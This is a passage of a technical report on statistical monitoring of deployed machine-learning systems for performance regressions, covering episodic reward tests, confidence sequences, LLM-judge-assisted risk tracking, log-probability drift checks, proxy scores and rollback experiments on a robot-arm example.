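In the example, this is (10/9 × 10)/4 = 2.78. The gain is never less than 1, and it is largest when some parts of the episode are much noisier than others. In a simulated pendulum task, the variances of different steps differed by up to five orders of magnitude.

Greenberg and Mannor prove that no test with the same false-alarm probability is more likely to detect a fault than the weighted test, provided that the rewards are jointly normal and the fault lowers every step's reward by the same amount without changing the covariances. Operators don't have to choose the size of the drop in advance, as they do with CUSUM. If the rewards are not normal, the weighted test is still at least as good as the plain mean when it covers many episodes, but a better test may exist.

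The requirement of a uniform drop is restrictive. If the two rewards in the example have a correlation of 0.5, the weights become 1.11 and −0.07. The noisy reward gets a negative weight because a high value suggests that the less noisy reward was also high by chance. A fault that lowered only the noisy reward would then slightly raise the weighted score.

For faults that affect only part of an episode, Greenberg and Mannor offer a variant that weights the time steps and then adds up the worst 90% of them. They also offer a mixed test that runs this variant alongside the plain mean and Hotelling's test.

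### Setting the threshold by resampling

Every extra check is another chance for a false alarm. In the HalfCheetah experiments, the detector ran 40 times per episode for 50 episodes, each time testing both the last 5 episodes and the last 50, for a total of 4,000 tests. Dividing a permitted false-alarm probability of 5% by 4,000 would keep the overall probability within that limit, but it would make each test far too strict, because neighbouring tests share most of their data and tend to raise false alarms together.

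Greenberg and Mannor instead set the threshold by simulation, with a procedure they call BFAR (bootstrap for false alarm rate control). It uses p-values, each being the share of healthy results at least as bad as the one observed.

1. Draw whole episodes at random from the reference set, with replacement, and join them into an artificial healthy run.
2. Perform every check on this run as if it were live, and record the smallest p-value.
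3. Repeat many times, then choose the threshold that the smallest p-value falls below in 5% of the artificial runs.

The procedure samples whole episodes, which preserves the correlations within them. The simulation took about half an hour per environment and test on one processor core, and engineers can run it before deployment.

A p-value based on 999 simulated results can never be smaller than 1 in 1,000. With thousands of checks per run, more than 5% of healthy runs may reach that minimum, and the threshold is then set there. Since no result can fall below it, the detector can never fire. The published algorithm checks for this and stops with an error. Simulating more results or tolerating more false alarms fixes the problem.

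### What the weighted tests detected

Greenberg and Mannor trained a policy for each of three simulated environments, froze it, and then changed the environment. They ran 100 tests of each change.

| Environment | Task | Reference episodes | Length of each test | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Keep a pole upright | 3,000 | 30 episodes | Cost of actions, noise in actions, pole length, mass |
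| HalfCheetah | Run as fast as possible | 10,000 | 50 episodes | Cost of actions, mass, gravity |
| Humanoid | Walk without falling | 5,000 | 30 episodes | Cost of actions, leg size |

A higher cost of actions means that the reward formula deducts more points for the same effort.

When nothing had changed, about 5% of the tests raised an alarm, as intended. The new tests detected every increase in the penalty for actions in all three environments, and every case of noisy actions in Pendulum, usually within a few episodes. The three standard tests had very poor detection rates in these scenarios. In Pendulum, the plain mean did not detect even a tripling of the penalty.

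Using two lookback windows also helped. In HalfCheetah, the short window was enough to detect a 30% increase in the cost of actions quickly, but detecting a 10% increase required the long one.

CUSUM's poor results are weak evidence of how it would perform on weekly averages, because Greenberg and Mannor ran it on individual time steps, whose strong correlations violate its assumptions. An engineer could also compute a weighted score for each episode and run CUSUM on those scores.

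With a longer pendulum, some rewards fell while the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, and both new weighted tests had trouble. Only the mixed test handled every scenario. With a shorter pendulum, the weighted tests raised alarms even though the average reward had increased. Greenberg and Mannor count this as an advantage because it can reveal a change in the environment before the change does damage, but for an operator who cares about total reward, it is a false alarm.

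### Bounds that hold at every check

With CUSUM or BFAR, a healthy system will set off a false alarm if monitoring goes on long enough. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method instead limits the probability that a false alarm ever happens.

Ordinary confidence bounds do not allow this. A 90% bound has a 10% chance of being wrong when the analyst calculates it once, on a sample whose size was fixed in advance. Recalculating it after each new result creates more chances for error. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated 1,000 sequences of coin flips and recalculated an ordinary bound as each sequence grew to 1,000 flips. The share of sequences in which the bound had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

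A *time-uniform* bound covers all the looks together. If R_T is the model's true expected loss in service and L_t is a lower bound after t results, the requirement is

P(R_T < L_t for some t ≥ 1) ≤ δ_T

A series of such bounds is a *confidence sequence*. The crudest way to build one is to divide the permitted error probability δ_T among the looks, giving the i-th look 6δ_T/(π²i²). These shares add up to δ_T over infinitely many looks. If δ_T is 5% and the noise is roughly normal, the margin has to be 1.9 standard errors at the first look, 3.4 at the tenth and 4.5 at the hundredth. If each look adds the same amount of data, the standard error shrinks tenfold from the first look to the hundredth, so the bound still tightens.

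This construction gives a looser bound than necessary because it ignores the overlap between looks. A tighter bound comes from an imaginary bet. Say that a model had an error rate of 5% at release and its operators tolerate an increase of 5 percentage points. A sceptic starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the error rate is at most 10%. Each wrong answer from the model multiplies her money by 2.8, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.8. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so she can expect no profit. By Ville's inequality, her chance of *ever* reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20. If she reaches $20, the operators can reject the claim at that moment, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the model's whole life.

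If the error rate has risen to 8%, the model is worse than at release but still within tolerance, and the bettor gradually loses money. If it has risen to 30%, she reaches $20 after roughly 20 answers. The real method adjusts the bet sizes and applies the bets to every possible error rate. L_t is the highest rate that the bets have ruled out.

The error rate at release is uncertain too, so Podkopaev and Ramdas calculate an upper bound on it, U_S, from a sample of labelled examples. The alarm rule is

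L_t > U_S + ε_tol

where ε_tol is the tolerated increase. A false alarm requires at least one of the two bounds to be wrong, so its probability is at most the sum of their error probabilities.

This caution makes the detector miss some real regressions. In one of the simulations, 1,000 labelled examples gave a margin of about 2.5 points on the error rate at release, and the tolerance was 5 points. For a model with a measured error rate of 10%, the alarm line would be 17.5%. If the true rate had been 10% and rose to 16%, the increase would exceed the tolerance, but the alarm would almost certainly never sound. With a larger labelled sample, the detector would miss fewer of these regressions.

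A change in the inputs affects the rule only if it raises the loss. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits, then tested it on distorted ones with a tolerance of 10%. Only moving the digit within the frame was consistently harmful, although this distortion looks the mildest to a person. In a separate test, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the heaviest was consistently harmful.

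The lifetime guarantee makes detection slower. When conditions change over time, the method tracks the average loss since monitoring began, so a long healthy period dilutes a later regression. With the same 10% limit, if the error rate jumps from 5% to 25% after 2,000 healthy predictions, the overall average passes 10% only after another 667 predictions. After 10,000 healthy predictions, it takes another 3,333. The uncertainty in the bound adds to both figures. CUSUM largely avoids this problem because its sum cannot go below zero.

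Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a way around the problem, which is to start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. This gives a much weaker guarantee, an average run length of at least 1/δ for a healthy system. A δ of 5% guarantees only 20 observations on average before a false alarm, and matching CUSUM's 465 would take a δ of about 0.2%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another detector for the same task, whose expected delay is shorter for larger increases in loss.

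The method needs correct answers to compare with the model's, but they can arrive late. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* adapts risk tracking to cases where few correct answers are available. The loss must also have a known minimum and maximum. An error rate always has both, but a robot's reward has them only if the scoring formula sets fixed limits.

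### When the policy keeps changing

| Method | Reference | Main assumptions | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Known mean and standard deviation | Independent measurements with constant noise | Average time between false alarms |
| Greenberg and Mannor's test | Several hundred healthy episodes | Independent episodes from a fixed policy | Chance of a false alarm within a set number of episodes |
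| Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk tracking | Loss on labelled examples from before release | Independent examples, bounded loss, a fixed model | Chance that a false alarm ever occurs |

Every method in the table compares new results with a record of one policy's past performance. In a summary of the episodic test for general readers, Greenberg gives the intended order as train, freeze, test, then go to production. The packing arm, however, gets a new policy every Monday.

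Retraining harms Greenberg and Mannor's test the most. A policy that has learned to place items sooner earns its rewards at different times, which changes the means and covariances of the per-step rewards. The old weights then emphasise the wrong steps, and the 5% false-alarm rate no longer applies. In HalfCheetah, 300 reference episodes were enough to set that rate reliably. At thirty episodes a week, the packing arm would need ten weeks to collect 300 from one version, but each version lasts only one week. The test would be practical only if engineers could run several hundred trial episodes before each release.

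CUSUM's assumption of a known mean fails. Its baseline is fixed, which hides regressions once retraining has improved the policy. Another problem is that a gate with a 10% tolerance, like that of Qin and colleagues, can admit a version that has lost 10%, or 2.7 standard errors of a weekly score. CUSUM would then raise an alarm about three weeks after the gate had approved it.

Risk tracking can handle data that change over time, but Podkopaev and Ramdas prove the guarantee only for one fixed model. After retraining, U_S describes a version that is no longer in use. A policy trained on last week's episodes also depends on them, so the results are no longer independent. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention that operators can instead raise an alarm when performance crosses a fixed limit, such as 80% accuracy. That limit means the same thing for every version, but the proof still does not cover retraining.

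Restarting the detector with each version would restore the assumption of a fixed policy, but a detector that gets one score a week would then have only one score per version and could not accumulate evidence. The packing arm's operators could instead update CUSUM after every episode. Single-episode scores have a standard deviation of 40 points, so a 20% loss is a drop of one standard deviation, which CUSUM would detect after about ten episodes on average. A 10% loss would take about 38 episodes, slightly more than a week's worth. If the noise is roughly normal and the detector tests only for drops, a healthy arm would set off a false alarm about once every 31 weeks.

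Each version would still need its own baseline, which could come from its trial episodes before release. Thirty episodes would give a baseline with a standard error of 7.3 points. If the baseline were 7.3 points too high, false alarms would occur about once every eight weeks instead.

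## Monitoring when the true score is scarce or hidden

Every detector described so far uses a score, such as the packing arm's reward. A deployed chatbot usually has no such score, because nobody records whether its answers were right.

A regression in such a service can last for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's responses between August and early September. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. Users began to report problems in early August, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that these at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic's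 incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), announces fixes for all the identified causes on September 12. The Decoder adds that Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

Intermittent faults are hard to detect in an average. According to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*, a summary of the InfoQ article, the routing bug affected 16% of requests to one model in its worst hour. If the bug made each affected answer 10 percentage points less likely to be right (an invented figure), accuracy over all requests would fall by only 1.6 points. For a model that is normally right 80% of the time, someone would have to grade about 5,600 answers from that hour for the drop to equal three standard errors.

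### A few labels and many machine judgements

People can grade a small sample of answers, and a second language model can grade thousands, though it makes mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* keeps the alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk tracking but combines both sets of grades to estimate the loss.

Suppose the machine judge grades 1,500 of a chatbot's answers and marks 12% of them wrong. People grade another 100 answers and find 15 wrong. The judge grades the same 100 and finds only 11 wrong. It has undercounted by 4 points, so the corrected estimate of the error rate is 12% + 4% = 16%. In general,

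estimated loss = J_U + (H_L − J_L)

where J_U is the judge's average on the unlabelled answers, and H_L and J_L are the human and machine averages on the labelled ones. The bracket is the *correction term*. On average it cancels the judge's bias completely, however poor the judge is, as long as the labelled answers are a random sample of the same traffic. If staff label only the answers that users complain about, the correction measures the judge's bias on complaints and may be wrong for everything else.

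The judge reduces noise in the estimated error rate. The 100 human labels alone give a standard error of 3.6 points. If the judge disagrees with people on 6 of those 100 answers (it misses 5 errors and marks 1 right answer wrong), the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Matching that without the judge would take about 190 human labels.

A judge whose marks have little to do with the truth would make the estimate noisier than no judge at all. The method therefore multiplies both J terms by a weight η. The best value is

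η = Cov(true loss, judged loss) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(judged loss)]

for n labelled and N unlabelled answers. An uninformative judge gets a weight of zero, which leaves only the human labels. For the judge in the example, the best weight is about three quarters. The monitor has to estimate η from earlier data only, because the guarantee on false alarms does not hold if the current answers influence their own weight.

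In the paper's question-answering experiment, a small language model answered benchmark questions, and at each step the monitor received 1 labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones. The questions became harder from step 200. The model's true average loss since the start crossed the tolerated limit at step 280. The monitor with machine judgements raised its alarm around step 500, and the monitor that used only labels raised its alarm around step 530.

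The machine judgements thus shortened the delay by 12%, from about 250 steps to 220. They saved 30 human labels and took about 7,500 machine judgements. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the judge and on the prices of human labels and machine judgements. The alarm came on average at step 509 with the weakest of five judges and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. Even the strongest judge leaves a delay of 170 steps, probably because the monitored average still includes the healthy early period and the bound has to hold at every step.

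In a separate test without a harmful change, the target false-alarm rate was 0.15, and the measured rate stayed below it throughout. The other experiments used a looser default, a total of 0.25. An operator who wanted a 5% chance of a false alarm over the system's life would have to wait longer for every alarm.

### No labels at all

Some operators have correct answers only for data they collected before release. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses that data to train a second model, an *error estimator*, which predicts the main model's error on each input. Half of the calibration data trains the estimator, and the other half sets the thresholds above which a true error and a predicted error count as high. In service, the monitor checks for a rise in how often the estimator predicts a high error.

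The predicted errors can be far from the real ones and still be useful, as long as they rank hard inputs above easy ones. For example, an estimator might predict 0.3 for every easy input and 0.4 for every hard one when the real errors are 0.05 and 0.9. The ranking must still hold after the change that the monitor is supposed to detect, and Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult to establish without labels from deployment.

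Suppose an estimator flags 80% of a chatbot's wrong answers and 8% of its right ones. If the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, the estimator flags 15.2% of all answers. If the error rate doubles to 20%, the flagged share rises to 22.4%. The share also rises to 22.4% if the chatbot's accuracy stays the same but users phrase their questions differently and the estimator flags 16% of right answers, so a monitor that tracks only this share can't distinguish the two cases.

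It can miss real damage for the same reason. If the packing arm's gripper wears out, the camera images at the start of each episode do not change, so an estimator that relies on them will keep predicting good packing.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* criticises label-free monitors for relying on assumptions that are hard to check and needing many samples. In its image-classification test, noise gradually degraded the images, and the loss crossed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at around step 760 and the labels-only method at around step 800, while a label-free monitor raised none during the test. This is only indirect evidence about error estimators, because the label-free monitor was not Amoukou and colleagues' and the paper was promoting a competing method.

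### Replaying a fixed test set

Operators can also send the live model questions whose answers they already know. If they give a trusted version the same questions, they can compare the two versions question by question, which is much more sensitive than comparing their average scores.

In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) adapt McNemar's 1947 statistical test. In one case, they stored some of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's intermediate results at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. Its accuracy on 25,282 questions fell by 0.79 percentage points, from 42.4%. Based on the published percentages, the answers divide roughly as follows.

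| | Original right | Original wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheaper version right** | 9,490 | 1,040 |
| **Cheaper version wrong** | 1,240 | 13,510 |

The two versions agree on 23,000 questions, so those questions don't show which is better. On the other 2,280, the result flipped. If the cheaper version were just as good, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test calculates the chance of getting 1,240 or more heads in 2,280 fair tosses, which is about 1 in 59,000.

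An analyst who had only the two accuracies would probably treat them as independent measurements. The table below shows what that costs.

| | Standard error of the difference | Size of the 0.79-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as independent | 0.44 points | 1.8 standard errors |
| Paired by question | 0.19 points | 4.2 standard errors |

Most of the noise in an accuracy score comes from which questions happen to be in the test. A paired comparison cancels this noise by testing both versions on the same questions. At a threshold of three standard errors, it can detect a drop of about 0.6 points, while an unpaired comparison can detect a drop of about 1.3 points.

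The number of flips alone is a poor alarm signal, and their direction matters much more. Kübler and colleagues reran the unchanged model and also served it with different software and hardware. These changes should make no difference in theory, but rounding errors flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of the results. Another low-precision version flipped 8.7% of them, almost as many as the damaged one, with no loss of accuracy.

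The paper's most striking claim is that the method can detect a drop of 0.3 points, but the evidence for this, from a 70-billion-parameter model, is weaker than in the case above. The p-value for all questions together was 2.5%. The decision rule flags a model if any of three related tests gives a p-value under 5%, which could produce false alarms in up to 15% of comparisons. This may be acceptable for a single decision about a new version, but a monitor that repeats the test every day needs a stricter threshold or the confidence sequences described earlier.

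The packing arm could use the same idea, with a version of the test for scores other than right or wrong. Engineers would run last week's policy and this week's on the same thirty boxes of items, laid out the same way. If the layout accounts for half of the variance in episode scores, thirty paired episodes per policy give as much information about the difference between the policies as sixty unpaired episodes per policy.

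Cost limits how often operators can rerun a test. Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions whose results rarely change. They ran one model ten times with some added randomness on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, and the results for 5,604 of them never changed. Removing those questions cut the test almost in half and kept 86% to 89% of the changed results in two degraded versions of the model.

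Public daily benchmarks are much smaller. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tests 16 commercial and open models on just over a hundred everyday tasks, such as identifying birds and decoding ciphers. A complete run costs about $50, and the team planned to test the most expensive models less than daily to stay within budget. In the second half of August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 averaged 73% and 72% and repeatedly overtook each other. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues think such fluctuations suggest that models may improve and degrade after release.

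Chance could explain the swaps just as well. If 10% of an unchanged model's results flip from one day to the next, its score on 105 questions will typically move by about 3 points. A real drop would have to be around 9 points to stand out clearly. The result of an earlier trial run in July, which suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol had become worse within days, has better support because OpenAI reported on July 29 that it had changed the model.

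A replayed test also covers less than a monitor on real traffic. If users start asking about something new that the model handles badly, the old questions will not reveal it. And a test would have detected a routing bug like Anthropic's only if its questions had taken the same faulty path as users' requests.

### Detecting that something changed

A cheaper check records a language model's output probabilities instead of measuring quality. The model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some services return the logarithms of the few highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record these logarithms.

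Token log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests because the hardware and the other requests in the queue affect rounding. The method therefore collects several replies from each of two periods, averages each token's log-probability within each period, and takes the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. It then repeatedly shuffles the replies between the periods and recalculates this difference to estimate how large it would be by chance.

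Chauvin and colleagues tested this on 290 altered copies of five small models. They report AUC, the probability that a changed model produces a larger difference than an unchanged one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing the text of replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

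The uncertainty ranges of the top two AUCs overlap, so the overall advantage over the algebra questions may be due to chance. The advantage in cost is not. Log-probability tracking was also clearly better at finding small changes. When Chauvin and colleagues set some of a model's weights to zero, it reliably detected the loss of one weight in 1,024, whereas the algebra questions needed one in 16 and the text comparison needed half. It could even detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. (LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less, was difficult for all three methods.)

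One such step is very unlikely to make a model noticeably worse. The method takes absolute differences, so an alarm shows that the measured values have changed, but not whether the model got better or worse. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. In one, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the service splits text. Two of the providers they contacted about earlier suspected changes declined to give details, and two did not reply. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 suspected changes made a model worse, or whether all were real.

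The method is still useful for deciding when to run a larger test. Chauvin and colleagues describe an earlier project that ran benchmarks on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. An operator could instead check log-probabilities every hour for almost nothing and pay for a large paired test only after an alarm, much as a hospital can with drift alarms. This requires a service that returns log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large gateway to language models, 23% of the working endpoints did.

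### Proxy scores that stay high

When operators can't check whether answers are right, they sometimes monitor qualities that tend to accompany right answers. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested three of these *proxy scores*. *Consistency* measures how often several replies to the same question reach the same answer. *Coherence* is high when neighbouring steps in the model's reasoning do not contradict each other. *Stability* measures how similarly several replies are worded.

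Şenol gave language models 100-turn conversations about topics such as warehouse stock or a budget. Each turn reported changes and asked a question with one correct answer, which a separate program calculated. GPT-4o-mini's scores, averaged over thirty conversations, were as follows.

| Score | Early in the conversation | Late in the conversation | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 | −87% |
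| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 | −19% |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 | −13% |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 | +4% |

A detector with a 15% threshold would have missed the collapse in accuracy if it had monitored coherence or stability. If it had monitored consistency, it would have fired, but late. Accuracy halved between turns 6 and 15 while consistency rose, and most of the accuracy was gone by turn 20.

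This is probably because a model can build consistently on an earlier mistake. If it miscounts a delivery of crates on turn 7, the wrong total stays in the transcript, and on turn 8 the model may correctly add the next delivery to it. Three sampled replies will then agree, contain no contradictions, and all be wrong. In conversations where the questions never became harder, accuracy after turn 20 was 10% to 14%. When Şenol replaced the transcript with a correct summary of the stock or budget, accuracy was 82% to 86%.

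In a second analysis, Şenol kept the correct summaries and made the questions harder partway through, which is a milder regression. A CUSUM on true accuracy detected 13 to 15 of 18 such changes, depending on the model. The same detector on coherence detected 5 to 8, and usually took longer to do so. Coherence therefore contains some information about accuracy, but too little to replace it.

These models were not strong by 2026 standards, and Şenol notes that even the hardest questions were too easy to test a newer one, Gemma 4 31B. Better systems may not collapse as quickly, but the warning about proxies plausibly still applies, since any model that works from a wrong premise can produce fluent and repeatable errors.

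One conversation contains little evidence, even for an operator who has the correct answers. Şenol calculates that for a model with 80% accuracy, a check on the last 20 turns with a 5% false-alarm risk has an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if the drop is at least about 24 points. Pooling six conversations reduces that minimum to 10 points, and pooling eighteen reduces it to 5.

### When the system affects its own score

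Sometimes the true outcome is observed, but the system has influenced it. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, study a model that predicts which hospital patients will need to return unexpectedly within 30 days. Doctors see the prediction and can book a follow-up appointment, which may prevent the return. To judge the model, the hospital would like to know how many flagged patients would have come back without a follow-up.

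Suppose the model flags 100 patients. Without a follow-up, sixty of them have a 50% chance of returning and forty have a 25% chance. If none got a follow-up, 30 + 10 = 40 would return, so 40% of the flags would be correct. But the doctors trust the model and book follow-ups for the sixty at highest risk. Of the forty flagged patients left without one, 10 return, so the measured figure is 25%.

The score dipped 38% even though the model had not changed. The dip came entirely from the doctors' growing trust in the model, and the score would recover if they stopped trusting it. The bias can also raise the score. If doctors give follow-ups to the riskiest of the patients whom the model rates as safe, those patients will look even safer as a group, which can hide a real regression.

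Feng and colleagues simulated a sudden increase in patients' risk and compared several versions of CUSUM. The version that ignored the doctors' decisions detected the change fastest when it affected all patients, partly because deploying the model had already lowered the measured score. In other scenarios, it was among the slowest.

One remedy is to randomise some treatment decisions and then reweight the results. If each of the sixty high-risk patients has a 10% chance of going without a follow-up, about six will, and three of those will return. Each of the six patients counts ten times, which restores the missing 30 returns. The other forty, who still get no follow-ups, count once each and add 10 returns, which brings the estimate back to 40%. The estimate is noisy because one extra return among those six patients changes it by 10 percentage points. Randomising also means withholding an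 appointment from people who probably need one. In the simulations, randomising led to faster detection only when the change affected the treatment that doctors otherwise gave less often.

If the hospital doesn't randomise, it can use its records to estimate how likely each patient was to get a follow-up, then use those estimates as weights. This only works if the records include everything that influenced the doctors' decisions. It also fails for any group that always gets a follow-up, because reweighting cannot recover outcomes that never occurred. Feng and colleagues point out that such groups are more likely when the model is more accurate.

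The packing arm would have the same problem if it learned to set awkward items aside for a person. Its average score on the remaining items would rise, and a new version that was worse at awkward items would show no dip. To detect this, its operators would have to make it attempt a random sample of the awkward items and accept some crushed parcels.

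## How often injected regressions are caught

In a simulator, the true score is always available, so researchers can count how many injected regressions a detector catches. Qin and colleagues did four training runs of 13 iterations each on their two-arm peg task. At iterations 5, 8 and 11 of each run, they replaced the newly trained candidate with a damaged version. The dip detector caught nine of these twelve regressions.

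### Twelve regressions under three deployment rules

Qin and colleagues damaged the system by adding Gaussian noise to its policy parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The system consists of four neural networks that take turns controlling both arms and have about 426,000 policy parameters in total. Each network stores its parameters in arrays called *tensors*, and the noise added to each tensor had half the standard deviation of the values already in it. The damaged parameters have a correlation of about 0.89 with the originals, so the policy is degraded rather than random.

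They repeated the experiment under three deployment rules:

- **Promote everything.** Every candidate enters service.
- **Gate.** The candidate and the current version each attempt the task thirty times, and the candidate enters service if its mean reward is within 10% of the current version's.
- **Rollback.** Every candidate enters service, and the dip detector, with its 15% threshold, can restore the previous version.

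| Rule | Regressions caught | Average dip at injection | Iterations to recover | Actions without an injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote everything | Not applicable | 14.5% | 0.9 (one never recovered) | Not applicable |
| Gate | 12 of 12, before service | −1.0% | 0 | Rejected 22.5% of candidates |
| Rollback | 9 of 12, in service | 17.6% | 0.9 | None |

The detector's three misses all came in one run. They probably had the same cause, so the twelve results are closer to four independent observations than to twelve.

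The gate caught every injected regression, but these regressions were easy to catch. Qin and colleagues chose the amount of noise so that a damaged version would lose well over 10% of the reward. The twelve losses measured on held-out episodes ranged from 16.0% to 36.4%, so a gate with a 10% limit was almost certain to reject every one.

Those losses are also larger than the dips in service. The average dip under "promote everything" was 14.5%, less than the smallest of the twelve losses. The three rules ran separately with fresh noise, so chance may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that the gate retests the current version alongside the candidate, while the detector's baseline lags behind an improving policy. The gate therefore had both a stricter limit and a more recent comparison than the detector.

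The gate also needs sixty extra episodes per iteration, which may take hours on a physical robot, whereas the detector can use scores from episodes that the robot performs anyway. But with the detector alone, every bad version enters service at least once, so the two work best in sequence.

### The gate's rejections of clean candidates

Qin and colleagues call a candidate *clean* if they added no noise to it. Each run had ten clean candidates, and across all runs the gate rejected 9 of 40 (22.5%).

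This is not a false-positive rate, which is the share of good candidates that the gate rejects. Ordinary training can also cause regressions, so nobody knows how many of the forty were good. Qin and colleagues make this point when they report the result, but their discussion later calls the rejected candidates "good".

A rough calculation suggests that many of the rejections were correct. The noise in a thirty-episode score was about 3.7% in these runs. A candidate exactly as good as the current version would score more than 10% lower only about 2% of the time, so the gate should reject about one of forty such candidates. Noise alone could explain nine rejections only if it were more than two and a half times as large as estimated. All nine came from two of the four runs, where training could have been less stable or scores noisier.

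Another 300 episodes each for a rejected candidate and the version it was meant to replace would have reduced the standard error of each score to about 1.2%, small enough to tell a real 10% loss from bad luck.

### Why rollback did not shorten recovery

Recovery took an average of 0.9 iterations both with and without rollback, so detection did not measurably speed it up. Part of the reason is that Qin and colleagues counted recovery time in whole iterations. The published averages and standard deviations are possible only if one recovery in each case counted as immediate and every other took exactly one iteration.

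Suppose the packing arm's operators score each new policy on its first thirty boxes on Monday morning. If the score is bad, rollback can restore the old policy by the afternoon. Without rollback, the bad policy stays in service until the next retrained version arrives a week later. On a chart with one point per week, both recoveries appear to take one week. Likewise, the experiment's scores could not show an improvement in less than one iteration, and by then another round of training had usually repaired the damage even without rollback.

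The "promote everything" rule also had some protection, because the learning program kept its own safeguard under all three rules. This safeguard reverts a network whose reward has fallen from its past level. Qin and colleagues did not test what happens without it, so recovery might take longer in a system that lacks one.

There is one small sign that rollback helped. Under "promote everything", one of the twelve scores never returned to its baseline in the time available, whereas all twelve did with rollback. A difference of one case in twelve could easily be luck. (The deeper average dip under rollback, 17.6% against 14.5%, is also about what chance would produce. The detector acts only after a dip, so it cannot have deepened the first one in any run.)

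The type of damage also matters. Noise leaves the learning algorithm and its stored experience intact, so another round of training can repair the policy. If training itself caused the regression, perhaps because last week's experience was misleading, another round may repeat the mistake, and rollback could be much more valuable.

### Detection at different severities

Qin and colleagues also tested the detector on milder damage. They took the final policies from the four runs, stopped training, and added noise at seven levels from 0 to 0.5 standard deviations. At each level they made three damaged copies per run and ran each copy for thirty episodes, giving twelve tests per level. In the table below, a negative drop means the policy scored above its baseline.

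| Noise level | Average drop, from the least to the most affected run | Alarms in 12 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.3% to −0.5% | 0 |
| 0.05 | −7.7% to 0.9% | 0 |
| 0.1 | −3.0% to 4.2% | 0 |
| 0.15 | 1.7% to 7.1% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.1% to 12.7% | 0 |
| 0.35 | 10.9% to 21.7% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 17.7% to 27.5% | 11 |

The detector never fired at a noise level of 0.2 or below. The largest drop in any of those tests was 13.6%, which is below the threshold.

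At a noise level of 0.5, the detector caught 92% of the regressions. Across all six levels above zero, it caught 16 of 72, or 22%. At levels up to 0.2, it caught none. The detector and policies were the same in each case, so a detection rate can't be interpreted without knowing how severe the regressions were.

The noise level is not a good measure of severity either. At 0.35, one run lost 10.9% of its reward on average and another lost 21.7%. It is more useful to state the detection rate for a given loss of *score*. If the measured dip varies around the true loss with a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, as calculated earlier for the packing arm, a single check with a 15% threshold has these chances of raising an alarm:

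| True loss | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 15% | 50% |
| 20% | 87% |
| 25% | 99% |

These figures assume that the baseline is correct. If it is too low, as it was in all four runs, the chances are lower.

The detector caught 9 of 12 injected regressions in the main experiment and 11 of 12 in the last row of the sweep, which used the same noise level. A difference of two is well within chance. The sweep also tested finished policies, while the main experiment damaged policies that were still learning.

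### Does noise resemble a bad retraining?

An operator who uses the 75% detection rate as a forecast for real regressions is assuming that noise damages a policy in much the same way as a bad period of training would. Software engineers face a similar problem in *mutation testing*, where they plant small faults in copies of a program, called *mutants*, and check whether their tests find the faults. According to *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025), it was unclear whether mutants of deep-learning systems behave like real faults, and nobody had studied the question systematically before.

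Some evidence supports testing with planted faults. *An Effective Data-Driven Approach for Localizing Deep Learning Faults* (2023) describes a fault-finding method and a collection of 745 models with one planted fault and 8,344 with several. It reports a correlation between detecting planted faults and detecting real ones. But those planted faults imitated common programming mistakes, such as using the wrong loss function or optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). Random noise in every parameter does not imitate any particular mistake, so this result offers little support for using noise as a test fault.

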